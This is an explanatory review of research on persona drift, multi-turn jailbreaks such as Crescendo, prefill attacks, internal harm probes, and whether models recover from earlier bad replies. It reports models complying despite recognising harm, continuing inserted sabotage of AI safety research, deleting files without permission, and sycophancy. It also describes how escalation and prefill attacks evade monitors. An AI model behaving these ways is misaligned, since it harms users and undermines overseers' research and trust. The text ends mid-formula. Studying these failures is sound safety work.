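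Many models drifted early. Of four Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session. A step is one action by the coding agent, and a user message can lead to many. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller towards the end than at the beginning.

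Coding software often compresses a long context by replacing older material with a summary, but this did not measurably reduce the drift. Over 169 compressions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as text from the real session, so the effect seems to come from the kind of context rather than a gradual build-up in a particular conversation.

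Some of these gaps depend on the choice of judge. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.17 with the main judge but only 0.04 with five judges combined, and it was indistinguishable from zero with two judges combined. The differences between models held up better. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, so newer models evidently don't all drift less.

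These results can be consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models close to the assistant end, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model's preferences. A model can stay close to the assistant end while it fixes a bug and still answer a question about its preferences differently because of the coding session.

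Ding and colleagues also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis. Its activations returned towards the assistant end, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. Monitoring only the axis would therefore have shown a recovery that was not visible in the answers.

Ding and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so they can't say whether a model that departs from its usual manner, for example by naming a favourite programming language, also becomes more willing to help with something dangerous. After the real session, several models broke simple formatting rules more often and wrote much longer replies, but their answers to direct questions about who they were hardly changed.

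### Reminders and their timing

To counter the drift, Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange into the context just before the question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a brief, correctly formatted reply. They compared it with other insertions on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5:

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
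|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of the same form on unrelated matters | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges also helped, so part of the benefit came from interrupting the session with almost any tidy exchange. The reminder raised the score by about 0.9 points more than the best closely matched exchange did. However, the reminder included a statement that the model had no preferences, and the test questions were largely about preferences. The model may therefore have followed a recent instruction without returning more broadly to the assistant character. On formatting tasks that the reminder had not mentioned, it worked no better than an unrelated exchange.

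The effect lasted, with Sonnet 4.5's scores still at the maximum after 20 further turns. But the effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards the level of no reminder.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared the content and timing of reminders directly. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 from each side. Four judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 at seven checkpoints. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved far enough from its starting point:

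| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

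Sending reminders only when drift was detected gave no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The trigger went off so often that the typical conversation received four or five of the general reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. This kind of trigger also reacts only after the behaviour has changed, which may be too late to prevent a harmful reply.

The content of the reminder made much more difference. For the most successful kind, a separate model acted as a critic, comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and writing an instruction for the next reply. The result is therefore little evidence of what the student could have noticed by itself. The critic also received the ratings on each item of the scale that the researchers used to measure success, which probably helped it. Leins and colleagues treat the result as exploratory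 and did not test the specific instructions on a fixed schedule.

The reminders in this study disappeared from the context after a single reply, whereas Ding and colleagues left theirs in place. That may explain why one set wore off so quickly. With the full description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. (The second figure includes the steep decline at the start, before any reminders.)

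Without reminders, the persona faded more slowly over time but was still fading at the end. The score fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints and by only about 2.4 per checkpoint after that. The continued decline seems to count against the idea that drift settles, but the conversations may have been too short to show where it would have stopped.

Leins and colleagues were trying to preserve an unusual character, and it is unclear whether the default assistant replaced it. If it did, the tendency that undermines a simulated student could also help a chat model return to its normal refusals. But the philosophical and therapy-like conversations show that a model does not always tend to return to the assistant character.

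### Settling somewhere else

Conversations between models show more clearly where behaviour settles, because no human keeps changing the subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model talked, their replies began in much the same region as other models' replies and gradually moved to a region of their own, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, the mathematical term for states that a changing system tends to approach.

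Even when the researchers assigned no side in the debate, the models' stable states leaned one way, with Grok 4.1 settling on more supportive positions and Claude Haiku on more sceptical ones. Ko and Geiping summarise an older example from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the exchange moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to something close to wordless symbols. That end state was very stable and nothing like a fresh conversation with an assistant.

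When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. A model's final replies therefore depend on its conversation partner as well as its training. Neither side sought harmful material in these debates, but a persistent human user may well exert a similar pull, and some models would presumably resist it much better than others.

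A conversation can also seem to have recovered when it has only become stable. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault had stopped sending the description of Paul after the first message, although the conversation was still in the context. In a reconstruction, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, for example by treating Paul as somebody else, and in none of 20 sessions with it. Failure was not more likely when there were more automated messages before the user spoke.

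Telling the agent about its mistake restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then ran further sessions in which agents that seemed to have recovered were asked who the user was talking to. Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description of Paul throughout. Most of the others said they were Claude, having reverted to the default assistant. That is harmless enough here, but their ordinary replies had given no sign of the change. Putting the description back restored Paul in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

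## Whether models notice that a conversation has gone wrong

Spontaneous recovery by definition happens without anyone asking for it, so it has to start inside the model. It therefore matters whether the model detects the problem internally and whether its behaviour depends on that detection.

People can mean at least three things when they say a model noticed a problem. Its activations may carry a signal that a request is harmful. It may write that something is wrong, in its reply or in the reasoning before it. Or it may act differently, for instance by refusing. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

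Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's activations represent harmfulness and refusal along two different directions. Pushing them along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, point out that a model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

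A model can also state that a request is harmful and still comply. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, seven reasoning models could identify harmful requests when asked to, yet still gave harmful answers. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that the user's intent was harmful and then solved the task anyway. AI agents, which act through software tools, do this too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which an agent carried out an attack.

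A model can also refuse without mentioning harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to help with a network of coordinated accounts on the grounds that the platform would detect and remove it. Refusing was right, but the stated reason is not evidence that the model had recognized the harm.

### What escalation does to the internal signal

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, the 2025 study that tested Crescendo against circuit breakers, also examined the models' activations. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues took five successful Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept each conversation's final harmful reply identical, varied only what came before it, and measured how the model represented each token of the reply.

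Probes, which are simple classifiers, were trained to interpret the activations. Their training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one prompt and one reply. On tokens held back from training, the probes were 99.7% accurate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 99.9% accurate for the version with circuit breakers.

Those accuracies are probably slightly too high. The researchers seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could be in both the training and test sets. The circuit-breaker model had also learned to separate the same two collections of text. Still, the probes clearly worked on single exchanges.

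For the Crescendo replies, however, the share of each reply that the probes marked as harmful usually dropped sharply when the researchers added one earlier turn to the last one, and it tended to keep falling as they added more. With the whole conversation in the context, the probes marked the reply as more harmless than harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the harmful share of the unchanged reply rose again.

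Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much the model's own earlier replies contributed. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so it hardly mattered whether the earlier replies were labeled as the model's. Hiding those replies when the model wrote its final one raised the share of harmful responses in some conversations. It barely changed the share in others, where the user's messages probably account for most of the effect.

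If the probes reflect how the model itself evaluates text, this makes self-correction less likely to work. When the model checks its reply, it rereads the same earlier turns that made the reply look harmless, and without a signal that something is wrong, nothing would trigger an unprompted correction. That would be a further reason to check replies in a fresh context.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. The probes were trained only on single exchanges and had to classify every token as harmful or harmless, so they might have classified a calm, informative conversation as harmless because of its tone. A blunt request may also leave traces in the activations of the reply that follows it, in which case the probes were partly detecting the request.

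Another limitation is that the attack succeeded in all five conversations, so we can't tell whether the readings would have looked different in conversations where the model refused. Both models are versions of one small model from 2024, and the study tested no reasoning models and no multi-turn attack other than Crescendo. Its explanation of why Crescendo worked on Llama 3 is plausible, but it may not hold for the models people use now.

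### A signal that may not affect the reply

Husieva and Alvarez got a rather different result from three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and three automated attacks, including Crescendo. They looked for signs of harm at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. They derived one harmfulness direction from whole conversations and another from single prompts.

The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It generally rose as the conversations went on, most clearly for Crescendo and one other attack. It was highest when the model had the full conversation in its context and lower when the researchers removed the earlier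 turns.

The harmfulness direction was only weakly related to the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The harmfulness signal gets clearer during multi-turn attacks, but it has little to do with whether the model refuses. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by hiding the harm from the model.

This need not contradict the 2025 study. The two studies measured different parts of the text, and a probe trained only on single prompts can miss a difference that researchers can find using conversations. If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right, the model has no signal it could use to correct itself, but if Husieva and Alvarez are right, it has one and mostly doesn't use it, which seems easier to fix.

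Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages in an attack are often more explicit, so the clearer signal in the newer result might only reflect a more obviously harmful request. Their evidence is also correlational. A direction that separates two groups of conversations shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model evaluates the request as harmful. The pattern may also depend on the kind of attack, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal direction before the reply begins.

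### Gradients as a warning sign

Another method, GradSafe, looks for an internal signal by calculating how the model's weights would have to change to make it agree to a request. It compares the direction of this change, called the gradient, with the typical direction for harmful prompts, and treats a request as more suspicious the more closely the two match.

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied this to 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. Against harmless conversations that another AI model had generated, the AUC was 0.98. Against 2,000 real user conversations it was 0.76. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 9% of the generated conversations flagged 91% of the real ones, so a developer who relied on the first test would have blocked nearly everybody. (Husieva and Alvarez also used generated conversations as their harmless examples,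 so their signal may look clearer than it would among real users.)

The researchers then varied how many user messages they scored together, always comparing against the real conversations and taking the highest score in each:

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
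| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, meaning that each harmless message adds something unrelated to the gradient. But on Qwen the method barely worked, and scoring the whole history was slightly better than scoring single messages, so dilution can't be a general rule.

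In the Crescendo column, the most relevant one here, an AUC of 0.31 means that the user's messages in a successful attack usually looked less suspicious to the detector than an ordinary person's, although nobody had designed the attacks to evade it. The detector reads only the user's messages, and in Crescendo much of the harmful material first appears in the model's replies. The result doesn't show whether a model could recognise its own reply as harmful.

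A chat model also doesn't calculate these gradients while replying. Even where the signal survives, a developer's software could use it from outside, but the model has no direct access to it.

### Recognising inserted replies

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether something in its earlier replies is off. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone else has written text presented as their own. They had GPT-5 write questions about everyday preferences, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters, and ended up with 1,527. For each of the eight models they studied, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings, which left between 346 and 673 per model.

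The questions were deliberately trivial, because a model that rejects an inserted statement about taking over the world may be refusing the content without noticing that it didn't write the statement.

The researchers then inserted text that argued for the answer the model did not normally give. They put it at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply followed by a user message asking for a final answer. The last version most closely resembles a manipulated conversation.

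They recorded three reactions, which roughly match the distinctions at the start of this section. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of the text was not its own. Disavowal means that it points this out unasked. Resistance means that it moves away from the inserted position, usually back to its normal answer, whether or not it says anything about the text. Claude Opus 4.5 reacted as follows:

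| Inserted text | Detected when asked | Detected, but did not resist | Resisted, but did not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Whole earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text it had written itself. When a whole earlier reply was inserted, it resisted about a third of the time overall but usually did not detect the insertion. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between how well a model detected inserted text and how often it resisted was only 0.08. Four of the eight models hardly ever detected inserted text but still sometimes returned to their normal answers.

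Detection also depended heavily on how the model was asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, or had an explanation of what to look for, its accuracy at detecting inserted earlier replies rose from near the 50% expected by chance to about 70%. A standing warning about inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points, depending on where the text was. But with the warning, Opus 4.5 also changed its final answer more often when nobody had tampered with the earlier reply, in 12% of cases rather than 1%.

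Models disavowed earlier replies much less often. In a separate test, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in existing conversations with text from another source and had 14 models continue the conversations. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. But when asked how likely a given reply was to have come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced replies from originals with an AUC of 0.80.

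In one case, a passage about unrelated software replaced part of a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the passage 100% likely to be an insertion when asked, but when it was only asked to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and responded sensibly to the user's distress.

A model's denial that it wrote something also needs to be compared with a control. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of inserted transcripts of an assistant behaving badly, but the researchers had no such transcripts by Opus 4.5 itself for comparison. On long coding tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

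### Style, preference and the model's own replies

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the inserted text. To separate these features, the researchers had other models rewrite the text in their own style while keeping the argument the same. For the three Claude models, this multiplied the odds of detection (the chance of detecting the text divided by the chance of missing it) by 4.7 to 22.7. The rewriting had little consistent effect on resistance.

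Resistance depended more on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference than on the text's style. Preference affected resistance in every model, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. Its effect on detection in the Claude models was much smaller, with odds ratios of about 1.7 to 1.8. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since preference affected its detection and style did not.

The likely explanation is that detecting inserted text and resisting it depend on different things. A model can use wording and format to decide who wrote a passage. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited something odd about the structure, mainly a visible reasoning marker that it rarely produces for casual questions. A model can give its usual answer without knowing who wrote the preceding text, as long as its tendency towards that answer is stronger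 than the text's influence. Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

However, part of the preference effect comes from how resistance is measured. If the inserted text already argues for the model's usual answer, the model has no departure from that answer to correct, so resistance will be rare in that condition almost by definition.

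These numbers don't apply to an escalation attack, because there the model did write the earlier replies. They are in its own style, so the main clue for detection is missing, and the model would be wrong to disown them. When the researchers gave the writers of the inserted text five samples of Opus 4.5's real answers to imitate, the model's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 9% to zero for earlier replies. Resistance also fell, but by less.

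Resistance doesn't depend on authorship in the same way, so it might carry over better. But the benchmark kept only questions on which the model's preference was completely stable, and contradicted that preference in one step. In an escalation attack, each reply is a plausible continuation of the last, and the model would often handle the requests inconsistently even in a fresh conversation, so it may have no firm usual answer to return to. Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge actions in their own earlier turns more leniently also suggests that resistance may be weaker in these attacks.

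Results were more encouraging in a further test of 331 questions on more serious topics, including ethics and attitudes such as power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its ability to detect the insertion fell almost to chance. When it objected openly, it attributed the problem to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, for example by calling an earlier answer "overthought". This is close to how self-correction should work. However, the questions were about whether an act was acceptable or a statement sounded like the model, and no user was pressing it for harmful help.

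The results also make recovery tests that use prefilling harder to interpret. A model may do well on these tests because the inserted replies differ from what it would have written, but do worse when it has gradually been led to write such replies itself.

### Raising a concern and acting on it

Anthropic observed Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations where the model wrote its own replies. In the cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 raised concerns earlier than Sonnet 4.6. This could also help in later turns, because a concern raised early enters the context before compliant replies fill it, and remains there. Sonnet 5 also offered crisis resources sooner in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

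Raising a concern early did not always lead to caution later. Sonnet 5 had trouble with risky questions that came long after a sign of distress, which is a fairly clear case of a model recognising a problem but not acting accordingly. It is also a much newer model than those in the activation studies. Anthropic's experts drew these conclusions from reading transcripts and gave no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

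Something similar happened in conversations about disordered eating. After a user disclosed the problem, Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to offer behavioural suggestions. It also more often mentioned personal figures, such as the user's body mass index or daily calorie needs, usually in supportive replies. The claude.ai system prompt reduced the lapses after early distress but only partly fixed those involving disordered eating.

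## How often models recover once they have gone wrong

To measure recovery, researchers need conversations in which a model has already gone wrong. They can wait for the model they are testing to go wrong by itself, which may take many conversations, or they can give it a conversation in which another model went wrong and see how it continues.

### Taking over from an older model

In December 2025, Anthropic published two tests in which newer Claude models continued real conversations begun by older ones.

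In the first test, the users had talked about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and had shared the conversation through the feedback button. The table sets the share of appropriate responses beside the results of two other tests on suicide and self-harm, all without a system prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
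| Whole test conversations | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 91% | 73% | 36% |

The three models scored about the same on single messages, but Opus 4.5 scored 55 points higher than Opus 4.1 when they had to take over a conversation. Opus 4.5 also scored higher on this test than on whole conversations, although Anthropic considers taking over harder. The two tests use different conversations, so this doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was better at repairing a conversation than at conducting one.

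These percentages are not quite recovery rates, because the older models had handled only some of the conversations badly, and a newer model could pass the others just by carrying on. If we assume that all three models pass every case that needs no correction, such cases make up at most 36% of the test, which is Opus 4.1's score. Opus 4.5 must then have passed at least about 86% of the cases that did need correction, and Sonnet 4.5 at least about 58%.

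Another problem is that the newer models took over conversations begun by an older model, which probably makes their recovery rates look better. In 2026, Anthropic had models continue coding sessions from just before the original model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Models were more likely to act destructively when the session was originally their own. Anthropic attributes this to selection, because sessions were included only if the original model had misbehaved at that point. This effect doesn't apply when a newer model continues an older one's conversation, so 91% may overstate how well Opus 4.5 would recover from its own mistakes. The older model's replies are also not in Opus 4.5's style, and the experiments on inserted text suggest that this can help a model resist them slightly.

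### Sycophancy and warmth

The ranking reversed in the second test, which covered sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 37%.

Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad replies, so many may have needed no correction, and even an ideal model would probably have scored below 100%. The models' scores can still be compared. If all three models continued the same conversations, and Haiku changed course only where it should have, then at least 37% of the conversations needed a correction. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10%, so it would have corrected at most about a quarter of the conversations that needed it.

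Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testing showed that users could find this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The explanation is plausible, because a user who has exchanged twenty friendly messages about a business plan may well find a sudden change of tone rude, and a model trained to please that user will learn to avoid such changes. However, Anthropic offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not train two otherwise identical models to check it.

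Opus 4.5 did well on other measures of sycophancy. In Anthropic's automated conversations designed to bring out sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, it and the other two models scored 70% to 85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. So Opus 4.5 rarely became sycophantic in its own conversations but usually failed to reverse sycophancy that was already present. Later reductions in how often models become sycophantic, such as the halving Anthropic reported for relationship guidance between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, therefore don't show that models have become better at reversing it.

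Neither test involved an attacker. The users in the self-harm conversations were in distress, and most presumably had no objection to a better reply, whereas someone working towards a harmful answer will try to undo a correction. The tests also measure only whether the model corrects the earlier mistakes when it takes over, not whether it would keep to that correction through another twenty messages of pressure.

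### The pull towards consistency

A model can tend to stay consistent with its earlier replies, as Anthropic describes, without having consistency as a goal. It learned to write by predicting text, and in most text speakers stay consistent with what they have already said. This tendency keeps long answers coherent and is harmful only when the earlier replies were bad.

Experiments with factual mistakes show the effect of earlier errors more clearly than safety tests do, because researchers can insert a known number of errors and count later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) did this with a long task that required a correct answer at every turn. The more errors the researchers put into the model's history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Long contexts also reduced accuracy, and using a larger model helped with that but not with the effect of earlier errors. The finding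 applies to models that answer without reasoning first.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have been shown. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models difficult multiple-choice questions after conversations containing wrong answers from the user or the assistant. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated an error already in the context. The models also became more confident. They resisted somewhat better on questions they would normally find easy, but this advantage generally shrank as the number of earlier mistakes grew.

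A model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a failed attempt at the Game of 24, a number puzzle, and looked only at cases where the model had explicitly and correctly judged the attempt to be wrong. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the failed attempt. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it had without one. Better error detection would not have been enough for that model, because the rejected attempt continued to influence its next one.

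### Wrong turns in ordinary tasks

The best-known evidence that models fail to recover comes from a study unrelated to safety. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and found that they did much worse when they received their instructions in pieces. A simulated user started with a general request and added at most one detail per turn. For example, the user might begin a maths problem with the question alone and give the numbers later. The user cooperated throughout and eventually gave every detail.

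"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with each task repeated to separate two kinds of loss. A model's aptitude is how well it does in its best runs, and its unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Receiving the instructions in pieces reduced aptitude only slightly but increased unreliability greatly. The models could usually still do the task, but in some runs they guessed at a missing detail, proposed a full solution too early and then built on that solution. The paper concludes that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

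The models often had several tries in a conversation, and any correct attempt counted as a success, but they still did worse than with a single try at the complete instructions. Their performance dropped even in conversations of two turns.

The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still have the gap. There is some disagreement about its cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models lose no capability but misjudge what the user wants when the request arrives in pieces. That fits the small loss of aptitude. But a model that misreads the user early still has to revise its interpretation when new details contradict it, and in the bad runs it apparently doesn't.

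Results for AI agents are more hopeful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed agents through tasks in which they made several errors. After recovering from one error, an agent also recovered by itself from 56.8% of later ones. The rate was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for errors of a different type. The consistency pull seems to help the model here, with a successful repair in the context serving as an example for the next. Some types of error may also just be easier to fix.

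Agents that completed their tasks had recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average, compared with 37.8% for agents that failed. Easier tasks would raise both recovery and completion rates, so the difference doesn't show that recovery caused the success. Agents also usually have an advantage over chat models, because a program crash signals an error, while a chat model gets no such signal when its reply goes too far.

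### After the pressure stops

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether models fail to recover only because the user keeps pushing. In each conversation, the user insisted more and more strongly on one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. In one example, the user maintains that toads are not frogs, then tells the model to disregard this and answer from factual knowledge, but the model gives the user's wrong answer anyway.

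The measure of what remains is the hysteresis gap, named after the way some materials stay magnetised when the magnet is gone:

Δ = p(wrong answer after the attempted repair) − p(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

A model has recovered from drift when Δ is zero, meaning it is back where it would have been without the pressure. For Mistral-7B on one set of difficult questions, Δ was still 0.66 after the user had asked it to ignore the earlier claims. For Qwen2.5-14B, Δ was close to zero on questions about common misconceptions but 0.27 on the difficult set, so the larger model was not reliably safe.

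Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions and counted how many of the 14 combinations returned to normal. Only 2 or 3 recovered when the user took back the claim, when the system prompt warned about it, or when the model had to verify its answer. Eleven recovered when the software replaced the history with a neutral summary, and all 14 recovered when it deleted the history. The last result is close to guaranteed, because removing the pressure leaves nearly the same conversation as the clean one used to define recovery. Deleting only some of the pressure helped, but in the five combinations where Shnaidman tested this, behaviour returned to normal only when all of it was gone.

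The criteria were strict. For instance, a combination failed if accuracy stayed more than one percentage point below the clean level, so a model could improve a lot and still fail. The models are also small and old, and the scores are probabilities of answer letters, which may miss corrections that a model would make if it reasoned first. Even so, the earlier claims continued to affect the models' answers after they were told the claims were unreliable, which is more help than a model gets when it has to recover on its own.

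### Harmful text in the model's own voice

An attacker who can write the model's earlier replies doesn't need to manipulate it gradually. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes two kinds of prefill. Full-turn prefills are complete replies inserted earlier in the conversation. Partial-turn prefills, which are more powerful, make the model continue a reply that the attacker began. Outside users generally can't use partial-turn prefills on Anthropic's newer models.

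Companies that run their own models can stop users from writing the start of the model's reply (prefilling), but anyone who downloads a model controls the whole context. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 downloadable models and found that none reliably recovered from a harmful opening.

Full-turn prefills are closer to a manipulated conversation, and Mythos 5 handled them about as badly as Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In about 2,900 automated investigations, another model probed its behaviour and could insert harmful replies in its voice. A judge then rated how concerning its subsequent behaviour was. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" than other recent Claude models but does not regard the weakness as new or actively dangerous. Claude Sonnet 5 also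 did slightly worse at this than Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic found that it had improved on most other measures of alignment. Improving a model's general behaviour evidently does not always make it better at abandoning bad behaviour attributed to it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran the most specific test in the card. The institute had models act as research agents and gave them a record in which they had already started to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without the inserted record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged anything in the institute's tests.

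We can't count the other 86% as recoveries, because a model can avoid actively continuing the sabotage without repairing the damage, for example by stopping without mentioning it or by doing very little. When Mythos 5 did continue and the inserted record included reasoning, its actions or statements to others conflicted with its own reasoning 69% of the time.

The institute cautions that models may never encounter such records in real use, and that they can tell its tests from real work when asked. It says the result could still matter because a model may start misbehaving when the user's intent is unclear at first, or when small transgressions grow into larger ones. A model that tends to continue its earlier behavior would then keep misbehaving. Escalation attacks depend on much the same weakness.

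### Recovery under deliberate attack

Salmani and Lewis continued their conversations after the first unsafe reply but did not count recoveries. The share of safe replies was still falling near the end, so fewer conversations must have been recovering at that point than turning from safe to unsafe.

In the worst case, 15% of replies were safe. For that share to keep falling, the chance of moving from an unsafe reply to a safe one had to be less than about 18% (0.15 / 0.85) of the chance of moving from a safe reply to an unsafe one. In the best case, with 44% safe, the limit is 79%. Even these limits overstate self-correction, because some of the returns to safe replies would have come from the simulated user's milder messages. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations measure recovery after partial compliance.

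Refusing firmly at the start may not help for long either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) grouped conversations by the model's first reply and found that those that began with an outright refusal ended about as harmful as those that began with partial help. A separate statistical analysis in the paper found that a safer first reply was associated with a safer conversation overall. Together, these results suggest that an early refusal delays harm more than it prevents it.

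In some test conversations, however, Anthropic's experts saw Mythos 5 draw on earlier turns to resist manipulation. In one, a simulated user requested the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 helped at first, then declined later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. In tests on violent extremism, it rejected attempts to "start fresh" and kept taking previous messages into account. The context records the user's requests as well as the model's replies, and a model that considers those requests together can overcome the influence of its own earlier replies. Anthropic does not report how often this happened.

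Harm can also subside without any sign of self-correction. In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) found that the severity of images produced by image-generating models peaked at the sixth step and then fell. The study had one author and used an automated judge.

### What a recovery rate is worth

A simple invented model shows how much protection a given rate of recovery would provide. Every conversation starts on course. At each turn, a conversation that is on course drifts with probability 0.1. One that has already drifted recovers with probability q, and if it doesn't, it produces harmful output with probability 0.25. If A is the share of conversations on course, D the share that have drifted without harm so far, and H the share that have produced harmful output, then after one more turn

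A′ = 0.9A + qD

D′ = 0.1A + 0.75(1 − q)D

H′ = H + 0.25(1 − q)D

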